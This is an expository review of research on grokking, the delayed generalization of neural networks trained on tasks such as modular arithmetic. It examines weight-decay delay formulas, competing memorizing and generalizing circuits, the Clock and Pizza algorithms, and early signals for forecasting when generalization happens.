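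## Weight decay and the delay before generalization

If weight decay causes the delay in grokking, there may be a formula for how long the delay lasts. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a known fraction at each step, so if a network generalizes once its weights are small enough, anyone who knows that threshold can calculate the delay.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues gave grokking its name in 2022. In their million-step run, a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters learned division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol and trained on half of the roughly 9,300 possible divisions. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance long after it had fitted the training half,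 and barely rose before step 100,000.

The delay depended strongly on how much of the table the network was trained on. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the steps needed to reach 99% validation accuracy. When the training set held about 25% to 30% of the table, 1% less data raised the median number of steps by 40% to 50%. Fitting the training set still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

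Weight decay helped more than any other change Power and colleagues tried. With training limited to 100,000 steps, it more than halved the data needed for generalization compared with most of the alternatives. This comparison did not measure how weight decay changes the delay. Their million-step run used no weight decay, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. That run was early evidence that grokking does not require weight decay, although weight decay might still determine the delay in runs that use it.

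### Why smaller weights might generalize

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that solutions that generalize have a smaller weight norm than the ones training finds first. They trained networks at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step. As the norm increased, training loss fell to nearly zero and stayed there, while test loss fell and then rose. A network that starts with a large norm can therefore reach a nearby solution that fits the training data but generalizes badly. The gradient of the training loss is almost zero there, so only some form of regularization can move the weights further.

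They tested this on 100 artificial examples that a fixed random network had labelled. A second network of the same design started with weights twice the usual size. Without weight decay, it did not generalize within 100,000 steps. When they varied the weight decay coefficient from 0.03 to 1, the time to fit the training data stayed the same and the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the coefficient. With starting weights half the usual size, the network always generalized quickly.

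Larger starting weights also produced grokking on ordinary data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found a long delay on MNIST when they used 1,000 training images instead of 60,000. On film reviews, a network with starting weights six times the usual size fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalize after about 1,000 steps, though less abruptly. On a set of 200 molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. There was no delay on the reviews or molecules when the starting weights were the usual size.

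Networks trained on arithmetic show grokking even without enlarged starting weights. The weight norm grows while the network memorizes, then falls below its starting value as the network generalizes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explain that a network needs larger weights when it represents the numbers poorly than when it represents them well. They almost eliminated the delay before generalization by keeping the norm small throughout training.

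### A clock for the delay

Once the network has fitted its training data, suppose that the gradient of the training loss is small enough to ignore. Weight decay then gives

new norm = (1 − ηλ) × old norm,

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient. After t steps the norm has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−ηλt). If generalization comes when the norm reaches a target value, then

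delay ≈ ln(norm after fitting / target norm) / (ηλ).

For a threefold reduction at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the delay is ln 3 / 0.001, or about 1,100 steps. A ninefold reduction takes twice as long, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the reduction factor. Lowering the weight decay to 0.1 makes both delays ten times longer.

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved a result of the same form for networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The weights start at α times some reference values, and the initial output is zero. When α is very large and λ very small, the solution changes abruptly after about ln α / (ηλ) steps, which matches the clock for a norm ratio of α.

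The proof also gives a reason for the target norm. At first, the weights are large enough to keep training in the lazy regime, where the network behaves like a kernel method. Once weight decay has shrunk the weights by a factor of α, they are too small to sustain this regime, and the network must change its features to keep fitting the data. With α = 3, the formula again gives 1,100 steps, but the theorem guarantees the timing only in the limit of very large α.

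In this limit, the change is also sharp. For any small fraction c, the network stays at the kernel solution until at least (1 − c) times the transition time and has left it by (1 + c) times that time. Lyu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. It fitted its training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. At those settings, weight decay takes 5.5 million steps to shrink the weights threefold, so this estimate has the right order of magnitude.

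The later solution isn't always better. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the kernel solution generalizes and the later one doesn't. Test accuracy stayed at 100% for a long period and then suddenly fell, which they call "misgrokking". The timescale set by weight decay predicts when the solution changes, but showing that the change will help requires a separate argument.

### Shrinking the weights without losing the fit

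The clock does not account for the gradient, but a network that keeps fitting its data cannot shrink all its weights freely. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proved that with squared loss, very small steps and very weak decay, training after memorization reduces the weight norm as fast as it can while staying among the zero-loss solutions. Boursier and colleagues reached a very similar result at about the same time. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) treats grokking in the same way and covers several practical optimizers, including AdamW, a common adaptive optimizer with weight decay, provided the gradients stay bounded.

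Musat's simplest example is a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. From starting weights of (−1, 1), gradient descent quickly reaches (0, 2), which fits the example but doesn't add other numbers correctly. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, which adds any two numbers correctly.

In this example, the clock greatly underestimates the delay. The norm falls from 2 to about 1.41, so at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01 the clock predicts a delay of ln(2/1.41) / 0.001, or about 350 steps. But the gradient keeps w₁ + w₂ close to 2, so weight decay can shrink only the difference between the weights. After 350 steps that difference has fallen from 2 to 1.41, and the squared test error has only halved. Reducing the test error to 1% of its starting value takes about 2,300 steps.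 The improvement is also gradual, unlike the jump in accuracy on modular arithmetic.

### Measured delays

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of the idea that weight decay sets the length of the delay, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They derived a delay proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio and compared it with 293 training runs. In most runs, a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW learned modular arithmetic from half of the entries in the table.

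The table gives their results for addition with seven moduli, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each row averages seven runs. The norm ratio compares the norm of the weights when the network fitted the training data with their norm after it generalized. The predicted delays are as published and agree closely with the simple clock.

| Modulus | Norm ratio | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
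|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5.3 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 67 | 5.0 | 1,610 | 1,715 |
| 89 | 4.1 | 1,416 | 1,328 |
| 97 | 3.7 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 101 | 3.8 | 1,326 | 942 |
| 113 | 3.1 | 1,119 | 671 |
| 127 | 2.7 | 1,004 | 585 |

Larger ratios went with longer delays, and the correlation between predicted and measured delay was 0.91 over the 49 runs. The predictions were less accurate in absolute terms, ranging from 20% too short to 72% too long. The measured delays varied by a factor of 3.6, but the predicted ones varied by only 1.7. A threefold reduction, as in the worked example, came with a delay of about 670 steps instead of the predicted 1,100. The predictions had these errors even though they used the final norm, which can be measured only after a run ends.

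The clock's predictions were more accurate when the researchers varied weight decay with the modulus fixed at 97. Every run grokked at coefficients between 0.1 and 1, and the average time to generalize fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 over that range. After adjusting for the different norm ratios, the delays were about 25% longer than predicted at 0.1 and about 13% shorter at 1. At 0.01 no run grokked within 15,000 steps, but a threefold reduction in the norm would have taken about 110,000, so the runs were too short to be informative. Stronger decay eventually hindered grokking. At 2, only three of ten runs grokked, after more than 40,000 steps on average, and at 5 none did.

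The error was larger when the learning rate changed. Truong and colleagues report that the delay scales inversely with the learning rate, and a straight-line fit accounts for 92% of the variation. Under inverse scaling, reducing the learning rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, should make the delay 20 times as long, but the average time to generalize rose roughly 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000. They suggest that the norm ratio may itself depend on the learning rate, and that very slow training may add other delays.

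The delay for multiplication modulo 97 was also longer than the measured norms imply. It averaged 3,320 steps rather than about 1,600, and was more than three times the delay for addition. The difference between the two operations is surprising. As Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo 97 has the same table as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, so a network given only unrelated symbols cannot distinguish the two.

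### Holding the norm in place

A norm that falls before generalization might cause it or might only be a sign of something else. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by holding the norm fixed during training. Several of them also worked on the delay law, so their experiment is not an independent check of it.

They first trained a small network on addition modulo 59 in the ordinary way. Its weight norm when it generalized was always between 54.8 and 56.4, even as the training set varied from 30% to 65% of the addition table, which looks like a target norm. They then trained the network again and, after it had memorized the data, rescaled its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

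The network generalized at every norm tried for this modulus, so it did not have to reach the apparent target norm first. But the norm greatly affected how long generalization took. At a learning rate of 0.001, the median time was 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 4,077 at the usual norm, 13,426 at 1.15 times and 27,925 at 1.3 times. Between 0.85 and 1.15 times the usual norm, the time grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value, so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled the time.

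Rescaling the weights once and then letting them train freely changed the time to generalization by only about 15%, because training soon restored the norm. In free training, then, the norm falls as learning speeds up. Truong, Doan and colleagues conclude that the supposed target norm is just the norm the network happens to have when it generalizes.

The rule depends on the type of network. In a small attention network, the time grew about twice as steeply with the relative norm. Adding layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, removed the simple relation between the total norm and the delay. With layer normalization, many of the weights can grow or shrink without changing what the network computes.

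### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking also occurs without weight decay. It did in the million-step run on modular division and in Kumar and colleagues' runs. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's network for molecules also generalized late without weight decay, and they infer that training regularized it implicitly. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, a network without weight decay eventually generalized perfectly, but the improvement was no longer sharp.

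Rounding errors may explain why some networks without weight decay never generalize. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the scores for the possible answers into probabilities by computing

e^(score of an answer) / sum of e^(score) over all answers.

In a classifier that already fits its data, larger weights keep lowering the loss, so training keeps widening the gap between the correct score and the others. 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e^(−17) to exactly 1, so once the correct score leads by about 17, its probability can round to 1 and the loss to zero. The gradient then no longer raises the correct score, and learning can stall before the network generalizes.

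*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) tests this explanation by replacing the softmax with a more stable version called StableMax. With this change, networks grokked on the standard tasks without regularization, and their norms did not fall rapidly as they usually do. Using more precise numbers also helped, up to a point. Weight decay may therefore help networks generalize partly by keeping the scores small enough for the arithmetic to work. Numerical problems don't always prevent generalization, since Power and colleagues' network generalized without weight decay or StableMax.

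Notsawo and colleagues replaced weight decay with penalties on other properties of the weights. One penalized the sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Another penalized the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank matrices. Both penalties produced grokking on modular addition. Networks in their experiments could generalize as the norm of the weights grew.

For a suitable penalty of strength β, they proved that the delay scales as 1/(ηβ). The network first fits the data near its starting point, then moves towards the solution that the penalty favours. Their formula for the second stage is

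steps = distance² / (ηβ × tolerance),

where the distance runs from the fitted weights to the nearest optimum of the penalized loss, and the tolerance sets how close the result must come. This explains why runs with different penalties can show the same dependence on learning rate and strength. The delay alone therefore cannot identify which property of the weights matters.

Not every penalty leads to generalization. In the earlier linear example with input (1, 2) and output 5, weight decay leads to the weights (1, 2), while a penalty on absolute values leads to (0, 2.5). If only the second feature matters, weight decay moves the model to the wrong solution, however long it trains. Notsawo and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to recover sparse patterns in a linear model. Weight decay caused a late, abrupt change in test error but no generalization. Deeper linear networks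 could recover the patterns without an explicit penalty.

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also report grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. They suggest it may be possible in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. On that view, weight norm is one of several measures of complexity.

### The missing target norm

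A developer knows the learning rate and the weight decay before training, and can measure the norm after fitting once the network has memorized its data, which happens early in a grokking run. But the target norm is known only after the network has generalized, and it varies between tasks and settings. In Truong, Doan and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 59, the target norm was 63 at a weight decay of 0.3 and 49 at a weight decay of 3. At a weight decay of 1, it rose from 42 for modulus 29 to 67 for modulus 97. Their rule for fixed norms has the same drawback, because it measures each norm relative to its value in a completed run.

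The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the target, but the effect can still be large. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, guessing a target half as large as the true one adds about 690 steps to the predicted delay, when the actual delay may be only 1,100 steps. Truong, Truong and colleagues offer a rule that forecasts the delay once the network has memorized its training data, with an average error of about 35%. That would be accurate enough to help someone decide whether to keep training a network of the kind they studied, but the forecast comes too late to help plan the run.

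The clock cannot predict whether a network will generalize, because it assumes that a better solution exists at the target norm. It predicts fairly well how the delay changes with weight decay in a familiar set-up, but less well how the delay changes with the learning rate or the task. It does not predict how sharply accuracy will rise. Lyu and colleagues' theorem does predict a sharp change, but only for very large starting weights and very weak decay, and a separate argument is needed to show that the solution reached after the change generalizes.

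## Competing circuits for memorizing and generalizing

Researchers have analyzed networks trained on modular addition to identify the solution that generalizes. They look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation, and usually test a proposed circuit in two ways. First, they check whether the weights and internal signals match what the proposed algorithm needs. Second, they delete parts of the network, which is called ablation. Deleting the matching parts should ruin the answers, while deleting the rest should do little harm.

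### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs and generalized after about 10,000. Each epoch was a single step, because they computed the gradient over the whole training set.

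They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The input layer turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle layers combine these through two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

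The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

A small example is 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, where each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the last. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. This is the position of 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The table shows the scores at frequencies 1 and 2.

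| Candidate answer | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With modulus 113, the extra frequencies matter much more because a single one would give a lead of only 0.0015. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

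The internal evidence fits this algorithm closely. A weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 hidden units in its middle layer, 433 respond almost entirely to a single frequency. The output layer uses ten directions in these units' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those ten directions, the test loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Deleting everything else instead halved the original loss. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

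### Gradual change behind the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in checkpoints saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before performance changes suddenly. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data with the key frequencies removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on those frequencies for sums it had already memorized.

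| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The generalizing circuit developed for about 8,000 epochs while training and test loss barely changed. Test performance improved only when weight decay removed the memorized material, which until then had interfered with the answers to new sums.

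These measures are better for explaining a training run afterwards than for forecasting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Here, the key frequencies are known only at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest, but this still requires knowing beforehand that the solution will consist of frequencies. All five of their networks finished memorizing at about the same time but generalized at different times, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict when generalization will occur.

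### Why the memorizing circuit loses

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay removes the memorized material because the trigonometric circuit does the same job with smaller weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a testable theory. They use "circuit" loosely, for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers.

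The argument starts with a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that both fit the training data, though only the generalizing one gives right answers on new data. Larger weights keep lowering the training loss by raising the scores for correct answers, while weight decay penalizes large weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces higher scores for the same weight norm. Shifting weight from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one therefore lowers the total loss, even when the network already fits its training data. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, the network memorizes first and generalizes later.

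Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough to produce grokking. They simulated two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. When the generalizing table needed half the norm of the other but grew more slowly, test loss fell after a delay. When the generalizing table needed twice the norm, test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, there was no delay.

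The amount of training data matters because a memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a circuit that computes the rule already gets new examples right. Suppose each memorized example needs its own weights with a norm of 1. Squared norms add, so D examples need a norm of √D. If the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce the same scores, the two circuits are equally efficient at 900 examples, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient when there are more. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. Since it depends only on how the two norms compare, they predict that the strength of weight decay will change how quickly the network shifts from one circuit to the other, but not the critical size.

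### Testing the critical size

Varma and colleagues tested the premise about efficiency by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized, with networks in which the trigonometric algorithm supplied over 95% of the output. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, while the generalizing ones did not. But individual runs varied widely, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

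The theory also implies that a network should stop generalizing if training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113, and then on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They named this "ungrokking". As predicted, it happened at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking is more specific than the familiar tendency of networks to forget old data when trained on new data, because the second stage of training included no new data. The effect also appeared on other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

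Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might share the network, which would give partial generalization, or "semi-grokking". The theory allows this but does not require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy. Others stayed at that level only for a time. One network trained on 1,532 examples had a test accuracy of about 55% for ten million epochs before it rose to 100%.

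Ungrokking is the more impressive result, because nobody had reported it before the theory predicted it. But the experiments also show that no single critical size exists. One network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Efficiency alone cannot explain this difference, because a circuit's efficiency does not depend on the order in which the network learns its circuits. Varma and colleagues conclude that the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds, and call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

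A dataset above the critical size also doesn't guarantee generalization within a given number of epochs. Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the table, or about 2,550 examples. The network with 1,532 examples had the same design and training settings, yet it generalized fully after 18 million epochs. Too little training could also explain an apparent conflict over weight decay. On addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. They suggest that a small table is easy to memorize, so only strong decay favors the general solution. Under Varma and colleagues' account, stronger decay would only have made generalization happen sooner.

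Varma and colleagues regard their explanation's dependence on weight decay as its main weakness, because networks can grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent's implicit regularization may play the same role. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) cites a case that is harder to explain, in which a network grokked under a penalty that pushed its weights towards larger norms. It concludes that several mechanisms may operate at different stages of training.

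Other researchers explain the effect of dataset size without competing circuits. According to *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), each added example shrinks the region of weight space where training loss is low, so that it overlaps more with the region where validation loss is low, and the delay disappears. *Grokking Explained* (2025) attributes the delay to differences in distribution between training and test data, which are more likely with small samples. It reports grokking with 4,000 and 5,000 examples when that difference was extreme. More data may not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity in which networks generalized from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one within the same budget.

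### Other algorithms for the same sum

If a task has several generalizing algorithms, each may have its own efficiency and therefore its own critical size. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm for modular addition, which they call the Pizza. They call the one described above the Clock. The Clock must multiply the sines and cosines of one input by those of the other, which a transformer can do with attention. When they replaced attention with a fixed average, the network used the Pizza.

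The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. That midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the line determines the sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the line is hard to identify. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. On addition modulo 59, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

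Small changes in a network's width or attention strength switched it abruptly between the two algorithms, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. Forecasting generalization from a circuit's efficiency would therefore require predicting which generalizing circuit training will produce.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of one more general algorithm. In both, each hidden unit responds to a set of possible answers that are close together on one of the circles. The right answer is the one that belongs to the active sets at every frequency. They prove that if the units respond as sine waves, the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus,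 so squaring the modulus only doubles this bound. By their formula, four random frequencies give the right answer at least an even chance of leading the others by more than 0.4 for modulus 113. Four is within the range of three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

This result brings the theory closer to prediction, since it gives a property of the finished circuit from the modulus alone. However, the paper also describes a related task, combining permutations, for which two teams analysed networks trained under identical conditions and reported different algorithms. Finding a circuit that seems to fit therefore does not settle how a network works.

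### From the data to the algorithm

The existence of a good algorithm doesn't explain why gradient descent finds it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) addresses this for a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. It describes training as a series of plateaus, with the network learning a new frequency as it leaves each one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how units in two-layer networks, starting from random weights, each come to specialize in a single frequency.

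*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier analyses assume part of what they should explain, because they begin by expressing the weights as frequencies. It instead uses statistics of the training data to derive the largest terms in the gradient, then uses those terms to derive which frequencies come to dominate. A single predictor of generalization would need this kind of derivation. So far it covers only a shallow network on one task, whose regular structure mathematicians have long understood.

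### Memorizing and generalizing in larger models

The most direct evidence from a larger network still comes from arithmetic. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a 48-layer transformer learned arithmetic modulo 97. While it was memorizing, the attention components that mattered most for its answers were scattered across all the layers. After it generalized, they were concentrated in the early and late layers, and bypassing attention in the middle third barely affected accuracy. The representations of the numbers had also formed a ring. So size alone does not prevent the algorithm from forming, but this is weak evidence about tasks without a compact rule.

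Language models do not seem to have separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared the components these models use to reproduce memorized wrong labels with those they use to answer new questions correctly. The two sets overlapped heavily, and the generalizing set appeared to lie inside the memorizing one. If memorizing builds on the general mechanism, weight decay cannot simply remove one and keep the other. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) likewise describes language models that first memorize facts by rote and then learn to generalize from them through further training.

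Memorizing circuits are difficult to find. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a very small one for passages that a model repeats word for word, but describes it as probably incomplete. The circuit may only trigger recall of information stored throughout the model. Varma and colleagues did not know how their modular addition networks memorized, so they counted whatever the trigonometric algorithm did not explain as memorization.

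Competition appears in some tasks beyond arithmetic. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies how small transformers use examples given in their input. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 different tasks memorized them, while those trained on more developed a general method, with few cases in between. The paper attributes this threshold to which circuit forms first, not to which is more efficient in the long run. Two experiments tested this explanation, one by slowing the learning of the general circuit and the other by helping memorization along. A theory of competing circuits therefore has to predict learning speeds as well as efficiencies, and Varma and colleagues say they can't explain why generalizing circuits develop slowly.

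Given the norms that a network's memorizing and generalizing circuits need at each dataset size, the efficiency theory predicts whether the network will eventually generalize. Researchers currently find these norms, and the critical dataset size, by training networks. The theory gives no formula for when generalization will occur and does not explain why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. It predicts a sharp rise in test accuracy if no other circuits have efficiencies between those of the memorizing and generalizing circuits. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, in which case the rise could be gradual.

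## Forecasting from early signals and smaller runs

A developer can also forecast from patterns in past runs without knowing why the patterns hold. The evidence may come from the first steps of the run being forecast or from smaller, finished runs. Neither kind of forecast meets the full definition of a single predictor, because both require some training.

### Oscillations in the early loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that the training loss of a network that later groks often oscillates in the first few hundred steps. They measure this without held-out data by filtering out the slow trend in the loss and adding up the squares of what remains over the first 400 steps. They call the total the spectral energy because it can also be computed from the curve's frequency components.

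The experiments trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects, at many learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The settings that produced strong early oscillations were roughly the ones that had high validation accuracy at step 10,000. In one run on half of the addition table, the network fitted its training data before step 300 and generalized at about step 7,000. A forecast at step 400 would have been made with 94% of the steps to generalization remaining.

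The evidence is that a map of early oscillation across the settings resembles a map of final accuracy. Notsawo and colleagues set no threshold for the energy, so the signal's false alarm rate is unknown. They identify high learning rates as a likely source of false alarms, since these strengthen oscillations without necessarily leading to generalization. They also count every run that generalizes as grokking, so the signal concerns whether a network will generalize by step 10,000 and provides little information about the delay.

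For the timing, they fitted a separate formula to completed runs:

steps to generalize = a × r^(−c) + b,

where r is the share of the table used for training. For addition, c was 7.73. With r in percent, which is the reading that gives sensible step counts, the formula gives about 1,900 steps at 40% and 97,000 at 20%. For permutations, c was 1.18 and b was zero, so halving the share multiplies the time by only 2.3. Someone who carried the exponent from one task to the other would be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

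### Separation between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a signal based on a network's internal representations. The inter/intra-class distance ratio, or ILDR, is

average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own class centre.

Suppose a network represents two examples of one class by the numbers 1 and 3, and two of another class by 5 and 7. The class centres, 2 and 6, are 4 apart, and each example is 1 from its centre, so the ratio is 4²/1², or 16. If the examples move halfway towards their centres, the ratio rises to 64. Golwala computes this ratio on labelled held-out examples in the layer before the output, and raises an alert when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

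In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alert came 500 to 1,300 steps (950 on average) before the network reached 95% held-out accuracy. An alert based on a falling weight norm came too late in all eight runs and would miss any network whose norm grows as it generalizes. The table gives single runs under other conditions.

| Task | Alert (step) | 95% accuracy (step) | Lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
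| Modular arithmetic, 20% of the table | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Modular arithmetic, 30% | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| Modular arithmetic, 40% | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| Modular arithmetic, 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |
| Modular division, 30% | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Permutations of five objects | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

The alert at 40% came late partly because the rule takes its baseline from step 3,000 and so could not have triggered earlier. That network generalized at the same step. More importantly, the lead ranges from nothing to 14,800 steps, so an alert does not show when generalization will be complete, as Golwala acknowledges.

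Every network generalized when Golwala left its training settings unchanged, so these experiments cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. But an alert does not guarantee that a network will generalize. When Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold at the alert, two of three networks failed to do so within 20,000 steps.

Anyone with labelled held-out examples can measure accuracy on them instead of relying on the signal. In five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alert was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so accuracy had begun to rise in all five runs by then. Much of the reported lead seems to be the time that accuracy takes to climb to 95%, and a person watching accuracy would have seen that climb too.

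Neither signal predicts how sharply accuracy will climb. Notsawo and colleagues record when validation accuracy first exceeds zero and when it first reaches 100%, and these times could be used to measure sharpness afterwards. But guessing lifts accuracy above zero almost immediately, so the first threshold would have to be higher, perhaps 10%.

Golwala presents a 1,696-fold drop in the variance of ILDR after generalization as evidence of a sharp transition, but that drop is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell only from 122% to 62%. Given that change, a 1,696-fold drop in variance would require the average ILDR to fall about 21-fold, but it rises when a network generalizes. A large increase in variance would fit the figures better. In any case, comparing the variance before and after a change does not show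 how quickly the change happened.

### A delay in language-model training

Language models usually see each training text about once, so they have no long period of repetition in which to grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay between memorization and generalization in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, after light fine-tuning to make it follow instructions. They then paired groups of texts with groups of questions on similar subjects.

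In the mathematics pairs that Li and colleagues show, benchmark accuracy rose sharply after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. Mathematics and code needed many more memorized texts than general-knowledge questions did. The researchers conclude that training loss cannot predict when a model will improve on a benchmark.

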